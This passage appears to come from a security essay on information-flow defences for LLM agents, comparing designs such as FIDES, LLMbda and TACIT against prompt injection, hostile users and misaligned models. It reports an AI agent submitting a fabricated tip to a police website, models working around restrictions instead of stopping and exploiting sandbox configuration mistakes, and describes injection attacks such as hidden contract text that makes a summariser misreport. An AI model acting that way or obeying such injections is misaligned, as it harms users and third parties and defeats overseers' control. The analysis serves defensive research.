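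Sometimes a system has the information it needs to block a harm but lacks the rule. One AgentDojo attack makes the agent create a calendar entry with no other participants. FIDES allowed it because its policy accepts a new entry if either the conversation is trusted or the entry's readers are permitted to see the data, and this entry leaks nothing. Costa and colleagues note that a small change to the policy would block the attack. They also list attackers who only want to run up costs by making an agent take extra turns or call expensive tools. Data labels don't record cost, but an invariant that caps spending per task would be easy to write.

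### When the danger comes from the model or the user

Most of these designs protect a well-meaning user and model from outsiders. If the model is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing something other than what its user wants), some rules still apply in full and others stop working. The table shows how each rule affects a misaligned model that has read only trusted data.

| Rule | Effect on the model |
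|---|---|
| Action allow-list | It can use only the listed tools and arguments |
| Invariant, such as a cap on refunds | It can't bring about a forbidden state |
| Permitted readers | It can send confidential data only to people who may read it |
| Trusted action | None, because the conversation is trusted |
| Either trusted action or permitted readers | None, for the same reason |

Many systems rely on the policies in the bottom two rows. The FIDES tests used the one in the last row for email and chat messages. A misaligned model that had read only trusted data could therefore have sent confidential data to anyone, because the trusted label applies to the data the model has read, not to the model itself.

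If the system treats the model as an untrusted source too, everything the model writes is untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks every consequential call. Integrity labels are therefore useful only if the system trusts whatever chooses the action, at least when its inputs are trusted.

LLMbda comes closer to constraining the model itself, because every plan has to pass the tools' own checks. Its weak point is endorsement, and Garby and colleagues concede that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing any value. RANDORI makes its endorsements early, but that doesn't help against a planner that was misaligned from the start. The program around the model can limit the damage, for example by letting the planner endorse only values from a short list.

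TACIT treats agents as adversaries, although Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that leading models already resist many attacks. Their reason is that if a company runs hundreds or thousands of agents with little supervision, simple mistakes are very likely to cause serious security failures.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT with hostile users in 11 tasks. In five, the user asked for secrets outright. In the other six, the user posed as someone with authority, such as an administrator who needed to replace passwords in an emergency. Without TACIT's wrapper around confidential files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted far better than MiniMax M2.5 but still leaked secrets in two tasks, both with a user who claimed authority. The wrapper stopped these leaks and didn't make the agents less useful. On ordinary tasks with planted injections, Sonnet gave correct answers in 99.2% of the trials with the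 wrapper and 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their set-up caused part of this gap, because without the wrapper Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about the injection.

The test counted a leak only if the secret appeared in the agent's output, and TACIT still shows the real contents to the user. So the result shows that a hostile request can't bring a secret into the cloud model's context, but keeping secrets from the user requires separate access controls.

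A misaligned model behind the wrapper could still do harm by writing bad code or overwriting files it is allowed to edit. It could also do nothing, which no safety rule forbids.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about one of the cases. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

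Neither Fortune nor Anthropic mentions an injected instruction. The tip contained no secret, and the website invites tips from anyone.

A rule against sending anything to outside websites would have stopped the submission without any judgement of the text, but it would also have blocked every example task that ends with a form. A narrower rule could let the agent fill in a form but block the final click. Anthropic also disclosed a case in which its model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before that step. A block in the policy engine would not have depended on the model following instructions.

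The table compares the false tip with a true one that an agent submits for a real witness. Both agents have read the police page, and neither tip contains confidential data.

| Rule | Claude's false tip | A witness's true tip |
|---|---|---|
| No submissions to outside sites | blocks | blocks |
| Trusted action, with the page labelled untrusted | blocks | blocks |
| Trusted action, with the page labelled trusted | allows | allows |
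| Permitted readers | allows | allows |

None of the rules treats the two tips differently. A stricter rule could require the text of a tip to come word for word from the user. It would have blocked Claude's tip, which Claude made up, and allowed the witness's. But it would also allow a tip in which the user lies. Rules of this kind could therefore have prohibited the false tip as an outside submission, although none was written to do so, but they cannot prohibit it for being false.

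Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that it reported earlier. Fortune reports that the company describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A rule for such a model has to cover every route to the same effect, because a model blocked from using one tool may look for another.

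### Must a harmful injection leak data or exceed its permissions?

In discussing their threat model, Odersky and colleagues argue that any prompt injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not given. If that were true, a system that prevented both would prevent all real harm from injections.

In the main example used to illustrate these rules, an agent compares confidential contracts and produces a summary of what has changed. It can read the document database and write to one output file, and a model without tools writes the summary. Suppose the other party to a contract adds a hidden sentence that instructs any model to report no changes to the payment terms. The summarising model follows this instruction, the agent saves the false summary in the right file, and the user signs a contract with worse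 terms. The user is harmed even though no private data has gone anywhere it shouldn't and the agent has used only capabilities it had.

The case where an agent makes a payment based on a document is a second counterexample. The agent has permission to send money, the user has asked it to follow the document's payment instructions, and the loss doesn't depend on any secret.

One could defend the claim by defining capabilities more narrowly. If the agent's capability covered only a payment of $900 to a named landlord, a payment to the attacker would exceed it. This works when the user knows the details in advance. In the document-directed payment, the details are in the document, so nobody can write the narrow capability before the agent reads the document. For the contracts, the capability would have to permit only accurate summaries, and a type system can't check accuracy.

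Elsewhere, however, the paper lists correctness among its non-goals and says that an agent may produce wrong results through safe operations. It also accepts that injected text can influence the agent. The claim is best read as a description of the harms TACIT is designed to prevent.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can fairly answer that these designs were never meant to judge content. Odersky and colleagues compare tracked capabilities to type safety in programming, which doesn't remove all bugs but makes whole classes of failure impossible. Garby and colleagues describe the document-directed payment as a limit of information-flow control in general rather than a weakness in one design. On this view, flow rules are one layer, and other layers should deal with truth, purpose and intent.

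I see no good objection to this description of the designs, but it affects how to read their results. "No successful attacks" refers only to the kinds of attack the policy covers, so whoever deploys the system still needs another way to handle the rest. That will usually be a language model or a person, and both make mistakes that the flow rules were supposed to make harmless.

Adding a layer of defense can also weaken the one below it. Costa and colleagues consider letting a system relabel a document as trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but they warn that this could weaken the policy's guarantee, since an attacker who fools the detector would also get past the policy.

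Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that adds a further layer of protection when the company tests its own models. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It might catch an agent that exploits an effect nobody described. It probably wouldn't have caught the police tip, because a model that works on web pages is expected to have internet access. Sandboxes can have missing rules too. When Anthropic searched the records of recent tests, it found that models had made use of several configuration mistakes, though none had led to a compromise of an outside system.

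The table lists the hazards with the kind of limit and some other measures that might help.

| Hazard | Kind of limit | What else might address it |
|---|---|---|
| False or slanted summary | Inexpressible | Links to the source text, or a second reader who compares the two |
| Fake link from a stranger | Unwritten | A rule that accepts links only from trusted senders |
| Payment directed by a forged document | Unobservable | Signed bills and records of who changed a file |
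| Padded amount on a genuine bill | Inexpressible | A cap on payments, or a comparison with the contract |
| Permitted reader, wrong purpose | Inexpressible with reader sets, partly unobservable with contextual integrity | Labels for type and purpose, or a separate session for each task |
| Disclosures that add up | Inexpressible with labels alone, unobservable across agents | Shared limits on total disclosure, or random noise in each answer |
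| Tool effect that nobody described | Unwritten, or unobservable if another firm runs the tool | A sandbox and tests of the tool |
| Unwanted calendar entries or wasted money | Unwritten | A stricter policy, or a cap on calls and spending |
| Misaligned model that has read only trusted data | Unwritten for leaks, inexpressible for bad work | Permitted-readers checks without exceptions, fewer tools, and monitoring |
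| Malicious user | Unwritten for data the user may not see, inexpressible for lies | Access controls on the user, and logs |
| False tip to the police | Unwritten as an outside submission, inexpressible as a falsehood | A block on form submissions, or a person's review |
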